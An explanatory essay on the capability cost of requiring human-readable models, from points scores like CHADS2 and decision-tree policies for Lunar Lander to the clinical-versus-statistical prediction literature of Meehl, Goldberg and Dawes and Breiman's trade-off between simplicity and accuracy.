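# How much capability is lost when learned policies must take a form people can check

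## What is restricted, and how the loss is measured

Many decisions now rest on rules that a computer has learned from data. Some of these rules are human-checkable, meaning that a person can read them and test them against what they should do. Examples are a points score, a small decision tree or a short program. Other rules are neural networks, which are formulas with thousands to billions of numerical settings. Some people argue that only human-checkable rules are acceptable where errors are dangerous. People disagree about how much performance we lose by requiring such rules, and the answer depends on the task and on how we measure the loss.

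CHADS2 is a points score that fits on a card and that doctors have used to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) reproduces the card: one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A 78-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure has 3 points, which corresponds to a risk of 5.9%. The risk ranges from 1.9% at 0 points to 18.2% at 6. A panel of experts chose the items and the points.

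Researchers test learning methods on Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a simulated spacecraft landing. At each step a controller receives eight numbers: the craft's horizontal and vertical position and speed, its tilt, its rate of turn, and whether each leg touches the ground. The controller then fires the main engine, the left or right side engine, or no engine. Each step lasts a fiftieth of a second in *lunar_lander.py*, the program that runs the simulation. The next eight numbers depend partly on what the controller has just done, so if it tips the craft too far, it must continue from that tilt, whereas a wrong estimate for one patient does not change the next patient's case.

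Estimating stroke risk is a prediction task because each case has one answer, and that answer does not change the next case. Landing is a control task because it takes a sequence of decisions, and each action changes the next situation. The horizon is the number of decisions in one run.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A points score becomes a policy when people assign an action to each score. Hospitals do this with 2HELPS2B, a seizure-risk score that researchers built by machine learning from 5,427 cases of brain-wave monitoring (Yoo, 2022, *BIRDs (Brief Potentially Ictal Rhythmic Discharges) watching during EEG monitoring*). The recommended monitoring time is at least one hour for a score of 0, 12 hours for a score of 1, and 24 hours for anything higher (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical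 Intensive Care Units*).

In a control task, the designer assigns a numerical reward to every step. The lander's reward goes up as the craft gets closer to the pad, slows down and straightens. Each step of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3 points, a crash subtracts 100 and a safe landing adds 100. The return is the total reward a policy collects over one run, and a return of 200 counts as a solution in Gymnasium.

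A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Deep reinforcement learning sets the weights by trial and error, guided by rewards. Anyone with the file can print every weight, but the network is hard to check because there are so many weights and the effect of each depends on many others.

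### The readable forms

A points score is the most restrictive of the common forms. Its builder may decide which facts count and how many points each is worth, and very little else. CHADS2 takes two lines:

```
points = heart failure + high blood pressure + age 75 or more + diabetes + 2 × earlier stroke
risk   = the card's figure for that total (2 points mean 4.0%, 4 points mean 8.5%)
```

A linear rule allows any weights, including fractions and negative numbers. *ReShap* (2026) prints linear rules for the lander, with one weighted sum for each action. The sum for the main engine looks like this:

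```
main engine = -4.74 + 11.1x - 3.73y - 8.10vx - 66.1vy - 6.90 tilt + 4.13 turn - 2.42 leg1 - 2.39 leg2
action      = the one with the highest sum
```

Vertical speed (vy) is negative when the craft is falling, so the weight of -66.1 makes the policy favor the main engine more strongly the faster the craft falls, as a pilot would want.

A decision tree is a set of nested if-then tests. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, which holds an action or a prediction. An invented tree for the lander, with three leaves:

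```
if falling faster than 0.3: fire the main engine
otherwise: fire the right engine if tilt is above 0.1, else do nothing
```

In this tree, tilt matters only when the fall is slow, and no linear rule can express that exactly. But a linear rule can trade tilt against speed in a single formula, while a tree that tests one input at a time needs many splits to approximate the same trade-off. So the ranking from restrictive to permissive is only rough in the middle.

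An additive model is a sum of one curve per input. Linear rules are the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Again with invented numbers:

```
risk score = f(age) + g(blood pressure) + h(blood sugar)
f(age)     = 0 up to age 50, then 1 more for every ten years
```

A reader can check each curve separately, because the effect of age on the total is the same whatever the blood pressure.

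Short programs are the least restrictive. A program can name intermediate quantities, repeat steps and remember what happened earlier, and it can contain any of the other forms. *lunar_lander.py* includes a hand-written landing policy of about twenty lines, of which these two control the tilt (in slightly simplified notation):

```
target_tilt = 0.5 × horizontal position + 1.0 × horizontal speed
correction  = 0.5 × (target_tilt - tilt) - 1.0 × rate of turn
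```

The craft leans back toward the pad, more steeply the farther away it is and the faster it drifts. Other lines cap the lean at 0.4 radians, about 23 degrees, and set a target height that shrinks as the craft nears the pad. Learned programs often mix forms too. One in *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) uses a weighted sum of five quantities in an if-test to choose which standard rule for ordering jobs to apply next.

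All these forms need inputs that mean something to the reader, such as vertical speed, so the brightness of one pixel is generally unsuitable.

### Following one decision, reading the whole policy

People use "readable" in two senses, and a large policy can be readable in one sense but not the other. The word can mean that a person can follow a single decision, working out by hand why a situation led to an action, or that a person can read the whole policy and know what it would do in new situations. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton and computes a separate proxy for each sense.

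A deep decision tree can be hard to check as a whole even when each decision is easy to trace. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, any single decision takes ten tests, which a patient reader can trace in a minute, but an error could be in any of the tree's 1,023 tests. Kohler and colleagues cite Lipton's point that a compact neural network can be easier to read than a very deep tree. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, therefore want policies to be compact enough to read and simulate, as well as explicit.

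The linear rule that Kohler and colleagues print for Mountain Car passes both tests. In this task, a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The rule uses the car's position and speed to compute three sums, for pushing left, coasting and pushing right, and the car takes the action with the largest sum. Near the bottom, at position -0.5, with the car rolling right at 0.02, the sums are -0.53, -0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right. At the same speed to the left, they are 0.71, -0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. A reader can find the strategy, which is to push the way the car is already rolling, by working out a few such cases. This took a minute of arithmetic because the rule has only nine numbers.

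Both senses differ from having an explanation. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) describe tools that explain single outputs of a neural network by fitting a simple approximation around each one. They cite critics who object that the approximation may not accurately represent the network. This objection doesn't apply to a readable policy, because the policy people read is the one that runs.

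### How researchers score the loss

For yes-or-no predictions, the usual measure is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two patients who later had a stroke scored 4 and 2, and three who did not scored 3, 1 and 0. Pairing each stroke patient with each of the others gives six pairs. The stroke patient scored higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Ties usually count as half, so a model that gives everyone the same score gets 0.5, the same as random guessing. When the outcome is a quantity, such as a student's later grades, researchers mostly report the correlation between prediction and outcome, which is 1 if the two rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

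The loss is then the unrestricted model's performance minus the restricted model's, but the two may differ in more than form. *Machine Learning and Arrhythmia* reports a neural network for stroke risk, built on Korean insurance records, with an AUC of 0.727, against 0.651 for CHA2DS2-VASc, a longer successor to CHADS2. The network had 48 inputs, while CHA2DS2-VASc has fewer than ten, with points that its makers fixed in advance. Some of the 0.076 difference therefore comes from leaving out information rather than from using a points score.

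AUC also measures only ranking. When Ustun and Rudin compared ways of building a five-item score to predict re-arrest after prison, a crude score that gave every item plus or minus one point had an AUC of 0.698, and an optimized score had 0.699. But the crude score's stated risks were off by 21.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for the optimized score, a difference that matters a great deal to anyone who acts on those risks.

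For control, studies commonly measure the loss against the network's return. Ringer and Tokic trained trees to copy the actions of neural networks, a procedure called distillation. On a version of the lander with adjustable throttle, a tree with 1,024 leaves kept 89.8% of the network's return, and a pruned tree with 32 leaves kept 78.4%.

Such percentages depend on where zero lies, and designers put zero wherever they like. If a controller that fired engines at random had a return of -200, and one measured from there, the 32-leaf tree would keep about 88%. On Pendulum, a balancing task where all returns are negative, Ringer and Tokic's tree averaged -207 and the network -174. Dividing one by the other gives 119% for the worse policy. Kohler and colleagues avoid the problem by placing the random policy at 0 and the network at 1:

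```
score = (policy's return - random return) / (network's return - random return)
```

For video games, researchers often put a human player's score in the network's place.

### The representation gap and the search gap

A readable policy can perform worse than the best policy of any form because the readable form excludes better policies, or because the search missed a better policy that the form allows. The representation gap is the difference in performance between the best policy of any form and the best policy in the readable form. The search gap is the difference between the best policy in the readable form and the one actually found.

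In an invented control task, the best possible return is 100. The best tree of the permitted size would get 97, the tree a training method found gets 80, and a neural network gets 95.

```
representation gap  = 100 - 97 = 3
search gap          =  97 - 80 = 17
network's shortfall = 100 - 95 = 5
measured loss       =  95 - 80 = 3 + 17 - 5 = 15
```

As long as the size limit stands, requiring a tree loses 3 points compared with the best possible policy. The tree found so far scores another 17 points lower, but the best tree within the limit would recover those points and beat the network by 2. A published comparison would show only that the tree found so far trails the network by 15 points, and a reader might mistakenly conclude that requiring a tree loses 15 points on this task.

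Measured losses are sometimes negative. On the standard lander, Ringer and Tokic's network averaged 149, and the tree that copied it averaged 233. They guess that the network had overfitted, picking up quirks of its training that did not carry over. Whatever the cause, the network was a poor baseline there, so the result is weak evidence of how much capability is lost by using trees.

The representation gap depends on both the form and its size limit, because a large enough tree can imitate almost any policy but is too big for anyone to read.

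Separating the two gaps requires knowing the best policy of the permitted form, which is unknown for most tasks. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, computed it for tasks whose rules they could write down in full, including the probability of every outcome of every action. Trees trained by imitation performed worse than the best tree of the same size. They argue that a complex teacher's policy does not fit into a small tree, so it is better to optimize the tree directly for return than to train it to copy the teacher. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, searched for small trees on tasks of the same kind. On one task with 1.5 million possible situations, they cut a given tree's size by 90% and lost 1% of the optimal performance.

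A search gap sometimes shows up even when the best tree is unknown. When Ringer and Tokic pruned a tree for the adjustable-throttle lander, it averaged 163.5 at 126 leaves and 206.4 at 32. A 32-leaf tree can grow to 126 leaves through splits that don't change its behavior, so the best 126-leaf tree must do at least as well as the 32-leaf one. On those averages, the search gap at 126 leaves was at least 43 points. The averages are rough, since returns varied by 90 to 150 points from run to run, but a representation gap can't explain a larger tree scoring lower than a smaller one.

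Prediction has the same problem. Ustun and Rudin observe that when a points score does badly, its builder cannot tell whether the cause is the shortcuts used in fitting or the constraints on the form. Finding the best score is hard because the points must be whole numbers. *FasterRisk* (2022) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. On some datasets, Ustun and Rudin's method can still prove that no score within the limits fits the training data better than the one it found. For telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones with at most five items, the provably best fit had an AUC of 0.989 on new cases, while ordinary rounding of a standard statistical model gave 0.890. Both are points scores under the same limits, so the readable form cannot account for the difference.

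Researchers disagree about how much capability is lost when a policy must be readable, and about the benefit of readability. Some think little or nothing is lost on most of the tasks where people want readable policies. Others think a great deal is lost, especially on the tasks where neural networks have advanced the most. A third group blames the loss on poor search, and thinks that good readable policies existed all along but were too hard to find or too expensive to maintain. A fourth group doubts the benefit, arguing that a readable form does not by itself let people find errors.

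## Simple scoring rules against experts and fitted regressions

The claim that readable rules lose little capability is older than machine learning. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which prisoners would offend again after release. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his type of offense and whether he had held a job, scored each fact 0 or 1, and added up the points. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

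Burgess also had predictions from two prison psychiatrists. When they expected a man to keep his parole, the first was right 85% of the time and the second 80%. When they expected a violation, the first was right 30% of the time and the second 51%. Burgess's score, with a cut-off at ten points, was right 86% of the time when it predicted success and 51% when it predicted a violation, so it did at least as well as the better psychiatrist on both kinds of prediction. It also gave a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

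### Formulas against clinicians

In the 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of how well clinicians and formulas predict from the same information about a person. The clinician combines the information in their head, while the formula uses a fixed procedure based on how earlier cases turned out. The information could include an interviewer's impression if someone recorded it in a form the formula could use. Meehl considered only questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended ones. Within these limits, as Recht recounts, Meehl found that formulas were seldom worse than clinicians and often much better.

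Later reviews of many more studies reached the same result. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. By Recht's account, the formula led by at least about five percentage points in 46% of the comparisons, the two were closer than that in 48%, and the clinician clearly led in under 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) searched 56 years of research and found 67 usable studies. In the 48 comparisons that met their strictest standards, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. Recht gives the split as 52% for statistics, 10% for clinicians and 38% about equal. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) points out that the clinicians often had information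 that the formula lacked.

An advantage of 10% or 13% is modest, and around four in ten comparisons were near-ties. These reviews therefore provide stronger evidence that formulas are seldom worse than experts, and weaker evidence that they are much better.

The recent evidence is mixed. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025) covers 31 studies with 45,673 judgments, and risk tools again predicted violent and other offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (2024) reviews 41 studies comparing doctors with statistical models at predicting patient outcomes. The doctors ranked patients by risk about as well as the models, and sometimes better. This is weak evidence, since 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias. The doctors may also have known things about their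 patients that nobody entered into the model, which would violate Meehl's condition that both have the same information.

For diagnosis, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between doctors and rules mostly to how readily each calls a patient ill. Calling more patients ill means fewer missed cases but more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

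Recht argues that on Meehl's terms the formula wins almost by definition. Take 100 prisoners with identical records, 30 of whom will reoffend. Anyone who sees only the records can't tell them apart, so it's best to give them all the same risk. If we score predictions by squared error, a stated risk of 30% has an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a stated risk of 50%, and no figure does better than 30%. The best possible predictor is therefore a table of reoffending rates for each kind of record, which a clinician with the same records can match but not beat.

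In practice, nobody can fill in such a table, because 21 yes-or-no facts give about two million possible records and Burgess had data on 1,000 men. Any usable formula has to fill the empty cells with an assumption, and Burgess assumed that every fact counts the same. Recht's argument explains why some formula must do at least as well as a clinician with the same data, but not why such a crude one should.

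### A formula that imitates the judge

Part of the explanation is that experts are inconsistent. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used 861 psychiatric patients' answers to the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire that summarizes each patient's answers as 11 scores. Hospitals had diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the 11 scores and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic.

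Goldberg then built a linear rule for each psychologist by regression, which finds the weights that best fit a set of past cases. Each rule was fitted to the psychologist's own ratings, without using the diagnoses. Yet 25 of the 29 rules predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were modeled on. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their rules. When Goldberg fitted each rule to only 86 patients and tested it on the other 775, the rule still predicted better than the psychologist 72% of the time.

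A rule gives the same answer every time it sees the same scores, whereas a person, as Goldberg notes, gets bored, tired and ill. But the rule also discards any insight that a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg's equations separate the two effects, and with his averages they come to roughly this:

```
rule  = 0.68 × 0.46                                   = 0.31
judge = 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77  +  0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64     = 0.29
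```

The best linear rule for these patients has a correlation of 0.46 with the diagnoses, and the typical psychologist's rule has a correlation of 0.68 with that best rule. The 0.77 measures how closely the psychologist follows their own rule. The last product measures the insight that this rule leaves out. Inconsistency lowered the typical psychologist's correlation with the diagnoses by about 0.07 and extra insight raised it by about 0.05, so the psychologist's rule was slightly more accurate than the psychologist.

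Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists removes most of the inconsistency while keeping whatever insight they share. This average reached 0.35, and a rule that imitated it reached only 0.33. Goldberg concluded that a panel is more accurate than a rule that imitates one member, but takes much more work because every member has to judge every case. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann later pooled studies of such rules and found that their advantage grows after a correction for measurement error.

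### Equal weights and random weights

If a rule modeled on a judge beats the judge only by being consistent, the judge's weights may have no special merit. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, tested this by drawing the weights at random, and Dawes and Corrigan (1974) published the full comparison. They standardized each predictor by subtracting its average and dividing by its typical spread, which put a test score out of 800 and a grade out of 4 on the same scale. They then drew 10,000 sets of weights for each task, fixing only the sign of each weight so that better grades always counted in a student's favor. They also tried unit weights, which give every predictor the same weight.

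Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reprints the correlations:

| What they predicted | Judges | Rules imitating judges | Random weights | Unit weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
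| Students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | none | 0.97 |

The data on patients come from Goldberg. Both rows on grades cover the same 90 psychology students at Illinois. Two groups of judges predicted the students' first-year grades from ten facts, such as test scores and ratings by peers. The faculty ratings cover 111 graduate students at Oregon, and the predictors were an entrance exam, college grades and how selective the student's college was. In the ellipse experiment, people learned to estimate a value that the experimenters had computed from each ellipse's size, shape and grayness.

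In every row, random weights did at least as well as the judges, and unit weights did better than the judges. A unit-weight score always beats the average random-weight score because it is in effect the average of all the random-weight scores, and averaging cancels their individual errors.

Unit weights predicted better than regression for the students but worse for the patients. Regression fits some of the noise in the cases used to estimate its weights, so it looks more accurate on those cases than on new ones. Its correlation with grades fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on new students, below the 0.60 for unit weights, which are not estimated from data. According to Dawes, regression starts to outperform unit weights at 15 or 20 cases per predictor. The Illinois data had only nine students per predictor. The psychiatric data had 78 patients per predictor, and regression's correlation there was 0.12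 higher than that of unit weights.

The evidence in the table is weaker than it looks. The two rows on grades use the same students and outcomes, so the table has four independent data sets, not five. The judges' figure of 0.19 for Oregon's students comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because the admissions committee changed its rating scale from year to year.

### Why the weights matter so little

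If we replace the best linear score for an outcome with a unit-weight score, the new score's correlation with the outcome equals the best score's correlation with the outcome multiplied by the correlation between the two scores.

To see this, split the outcome into the best score plus an error. The error must be uncorrelated with every predictor. If it were correlated with one of them, changing that predictor's weight would improve the fit, and the weights would not have been the best. A unit-weight score is only a sum of predictors, so the error is uncorrelated with it as well. Writing *cov* for covariance, *corr* for correlation and *sd* for standard deviation:

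```
outcome             = best + error
cov(unit, outcome)  = cov(unit, best)
corr(unit, outcome) = cov(unit, best) / (sd(unit) × sd(outcome))
                    = corr(unit, best) × sd(best) / sd(outcome)
                    = corr(unit, best) × corr(best, outcome)
```

The last step holds because the best score's correlation with the outcome equals the score's standard deviation divided by the outcome's.

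Now take two standardized predictors that have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and best weights of 0.6 and 0.4:

```
covariance of the scores   = 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1.5               = 1.5
variance of the best score = 0.36 + 0.16 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5   = 0.76
variance of the unit score = 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5                     = 3
correlation                = 1.5 / √(0.76 × 3)                   = 0.993
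```

One predictor should get 1.5 times the weight of the other, but weighting them equally loses less than 1% of the correlation with the outcome. If the best weights reached a correlation of 0.50, equal (unit) weights would reach 0.497. Even when the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, unit weights keep 94% of the correlation. Researchers call this a flat maximum, because accuracy falls only slightly even when the weights are far from their best values. The loss is smaller when the predictors overlap, since a score that leans too heavily on one still picks up much of the other. If the two predictors here were uncorrelated, unit weights would keep 98.1% of the best weights' correlation with the outcome, instead of 99.3%.

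Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculated the loss from using equal weights for any number of predictors. Let *k* predictors be uncorrelated with each other, and let each best weight be equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Wainer's theorem is that replacing all the weights with 0.5 lowers the explained variance, which is the square of the correlation, by less than *k*/96 on average. The correct figure is *k*/48, because Wainer did not divide by the width of the interval when averaging. The loss is still small. With three predictors, the best weights explain about 81% of the variance on average, and equal weights explain about six percentage points less.

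Wainer adds that the same loss applies to any range of weights half a unit wide. The number of points lost is the same, but six points are a larger share of the explained variance when the predictors explain less. If the best weights lie between 0 and 0.5, three predictors explain only about 25% of the variance. Losing six of those 25 points leaves about 87% of the best correlation, compared with 96% in the earlier example. The real data look more like this case. Dividing the table's unit-weight figures by the best fit on the same cases gives 87% for grades, 89% for faculty ratings and 74% for the psychiatric patients, a loss too large to ignore.

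Wainer thought that unequal weights rarely improve prediction enough to be worth using, even when the best weights are known exactly. Einhorn and Hogarth, who had studied unit weights a year earlier, did not endorse them when a large sample shows that the best weights differ. The data on psychiatric patients support Einhorn and Hogarth's view.

### Where equal weights fail

Unit weights need predictors that matter and that point the right way. The two-predictor example shows how much depends on this:

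| Score | Share of the best correlation kept |
|---|---|
| Sum of the two predictors | 99% |
| The same sum plus eight irrelevant facts | 52% |
| One predictor minus the other | 11% |

A score loses almost no accuracy when a weight is off by half, but a wrong sign ruins it. With enough cases, regression would give irrelevant facts weights near zero, whereas a unit-weight score has to count them in full.

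A predictor that has a positive correlation with the outcome sometimes needs a negative weight. For example, a mathematics test full of long word problems may favour fast readers. If the test has a correlation of 0.5 with later success in mathematics, reading speed has a correlation of 0.2 with it, and the two have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the best weights are about 0.94 for the test and -0.56 for reading speed. Subtracting reading speed removes the unfair advantage of fast readers, and the resulting score has a correlation of 0.60 with later success. Adding the two with equal weights gives 0.37, which is worse than using the test alone. Statisticians call a predictor like reading speed a suppressor. Wainer advises checking that the predictors all have positive correlations with each other once each is scored so that higher values predict better outcomes, and looking for suppression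 if a regression keeps giving some of them large negative weights.

Dawes adds the condition that a higher value of a predictor should always point toward a higher outcome, whatever the values of the others. The relationship need not be a straight line. In the ellipse experiment, the true value was a sum of products of the three features, which no linear rule can reproduce exactly, but unit weights still reached 0.97 because the value rose with every feature. Body temperature does not meet this condition as a predictor of illness, because very high and very low readings are both dangerous. Someone who knows this can add up the predictors as before by replacing temperature with its distance from normal.

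### What people still contributed

In all these studies, people chose the predictors and knew whether each one raised or lowered the predicted outcome. Dawes regards this as the real skill of experts, who are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. For example, in a study by Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded from the biopsies did predict survival when combined by a regression.

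Goldberg's patient data support the same conclusion. Adding up all 11 questionnaire scores with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.34. An older formula that adds three of the scores and subtracts two others, again with equal weights, reached 0.44, almost as high as the best regression's 0.46. Choosing the right five scores improved the correlation far more than fine-tuning the weights did.

Rescaling the inputs can also change whether a linear rule beats the expert it imitates. In a study by Libby, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. Most of the officers beat the linear rules that imitated them, which at first looked like an exception to Goldberg's finding. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, several of which had a few extreme values, and 72% of the rules beat the officers they imitated. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified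 80% of the firms correctly, compared with 74% for the average officer.

This evidence compares simple rules with experts and with linear regression, and neither is the best possible predictor. The flat maximum compares only linear rules, so it doesn't show how much a curved or branching model might add. These studies show that the part of the representation gap between free weights and equal weights is usually small, but they don't measure the part between the best model of any form and the best linear one, which requires comparisons with machine learning. Clinicians believed that the telling signs of psychosis lay in patterns across the questionnaire scores. Meehl suspected that a simple sum would therefore do badly, which was partly why he chose the task. Goldberg's later work on the same data did not support this.

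The correlations are also low. Even the best linear fit to the faculty ratings explains only 29% of the variance. When Dawes told a dean that a formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with later ratings and the admissions committee's only 0.2, the dean replied that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that the dean was assuming the rest of the variation was predictable. The outcome might depend mostly on luck, illness and whom the students happened to work with. If so, a complex model would face the same limit on accuracy, and using the simple rule instead would lose little.

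### Broken legs and other objections

Some psychologists rejected statistical prediction for individuals because every person is unique. Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending, since that depends on his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied that if past patients tell us nothing about the next one, a doctor's experience is as useless as a statistical table.

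Other critics suspected that the studies had used the wrong experts. Dawes compared the formulas with the best individual judges as well as the average judge. Only five of Goldberg's 29 psychologists beat the unit-weight score and none beat the regression, while in the Illinois study no judge beat unit weights. Dawes complained in 1979 that critics had failed in 25 years to produce an expert who did better. That complaint is harder to make now, given the medical reviews published since.

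Meehl himself raised the best-remembered objection to formulas. A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the movies on a Friday, because he goes nine weeks in ten. If he has a broken leg this Friday, anyone who knows that will predict that he stays home, but the formula has no input for it. There are too many unusual facts of this kind to list in advance.

Meehl accepted that clinicians may notice such facts, but he said we should count how often they are right when they overrule the formula. They tend to do badly on that test. CogSci Summaries quotes Dawes, Faust and Meehl in 1989: "When operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'". Suppose a formula is right in 90 cases out of 100, and an expert overrules it in 20. If six of those are real exceptions, the expert fixes six errors and creates 14, and the number of correct cases falls from 90 to 82.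 Overruling a yes-or-no formula raises accuracy only if the expert is right in more than half of the overruled cases.

A formula's mistakes also look worse than an expert's. Dawes knew of a veterans' hospital that adopted a formula for distinguishing psychosis from neurosis, then dropped it because it made obvious errors, even though no clinician had ever outperformed it. The clinicians who replaced it presumably made more errors, though less obvious ones.

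Recht objects to judging predictions by their average success, because rare cases can then hardly affect the outcome, however much they matter to the people in them. Formulas also become less accurate as the population changes, and medical risk scores can stay in use for decades after they have stopped working well. Refitting a formula can restore its accuracy, and weighting each error by its harm partly answers the objection to averages. If missing a broken leg does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, an expert should overrule the formula whenever the chance of being right is better than one in eleven. A clinician who finds "too many" exceptions by the ordinary count may then be finding about the right number.

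## Small readable models against machine learning on tabular data

Since the 1980s, machine learning has produced many curved and branching models that may predict better than any linear rule. Researchers compare them mainly on tabular data, where each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a fact about it, such as age.

### Breiman's dilemma and Hoadley's scorecards

The statistician Leo Breiman claimed in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that accuracy and simplicity conflict, which he called the Occam dilemma. In 1984 he and three colleagues had published CART, a method that learns a single decision tree. He later developed the random forest, which trains many trees on random variations of the same data and combines their predictions by voting. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls that Breiman gave single trees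 an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction.

In Breiman's figures, the accuracy lost by choosing a single readable tree over a forest varies a great deal from task to task. On handwritten digits, the tree misclassified 17.1% of new cases and the forest 6.2%, a difference of about eleven errors per hundred digits. On medical records of diabetes, the tree was wrong 25.3% of the time and the forest 24.2%, a difference of about one error per hundred patients.

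Rudin, who builds readable models, thinks that Breiman blamed simplicity for the faults of two methods, CART and linear rules. CART picks its splits by rules of thumb and never optimizes the tree as a whole. A CART tree may therefore do poorly because the search missed a better tree, but Breiman took the poor result as a limit of small trees themselves. Newer programs find accurate small trees within minutes, even on large data sets. A linear rule can't fit a curve such as the risk of reoffending, which falls with age and then levels off, but an additive model can.

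Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, had made much the same reply in a 2001 comment printed with Breiman's paper. On one data set, all his models with 27 to 36 facts about the borrower did equally well on new cases. He then added small adjustments for overlapping groups of borrowers, but none improved on the plain scorecard. The scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had earlier built for the same data. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm, at least where outcomes are partly a matter of chance.

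Hoadley's evidence comes from one company, and few people would call a scorecard with thirty items small. But it is a fair comparison of the two forms of model, because the scorecard and the network were fitted to the same data.

### Comparisons from 1993 to 2020

Robert Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested rules that use only a single feature. His program divides each feature into ranges, predicts the most common answer in each range, and keeps the feature whose predictions make the fewest errors on the training data. On 16 data sets that researchers often used at the time, these rules were right 80.2% of the time on average, compared with 85.9% for C4, a program that learned whole decision trees.

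Two of the 16 data sets account for half of that difference. On the first, where the task is to predict whether White can win a chess endgame, the one-feature rule was right 67.6% of the time and the tree 99.2%. On the second, which covers soybean diseases, the rule was right 81.0% of the time and the tree 97.5%. On the remaining 14, the trees led by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Holte's result reflects the data sets as much as the rules, since most of the data sets evidently contained one strong predictor and little else that C4 could use.

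David Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, compared the best published result on each of ten data sets with linear discriminant analysis, a way of fitting linear rules that dates from 1936. He measured how much of the possible improvement over guessing the linear rule achieved. For diabetes, always guessing the more common answer is wrong 35.0% of the time, the linear rule 22.1% and the best method 19.8%:

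```
linear rule's share = (35.0 - 22.1) / (35.0 - 19.8) = 0.85
```

That was the lowest share of the ten, and the average was 94%. Hand argued that the last few percent often disappear in practice, because populations change, some recorded answers are wrong, and benchmarks rarely count errors in the way that matters to the user.

However, the measure overstates how well the linear rule does when guessing is very inaccurate. One of the ten tasks is to identify what a patch of an outdoor photograph shows. Guessing is wrong 76% of the time, the linear rule 8.3% and the best method 1.4%. The linear rule achieves 91% of the best method's improvement over guessing but still makes about six times as many errors as the best method.

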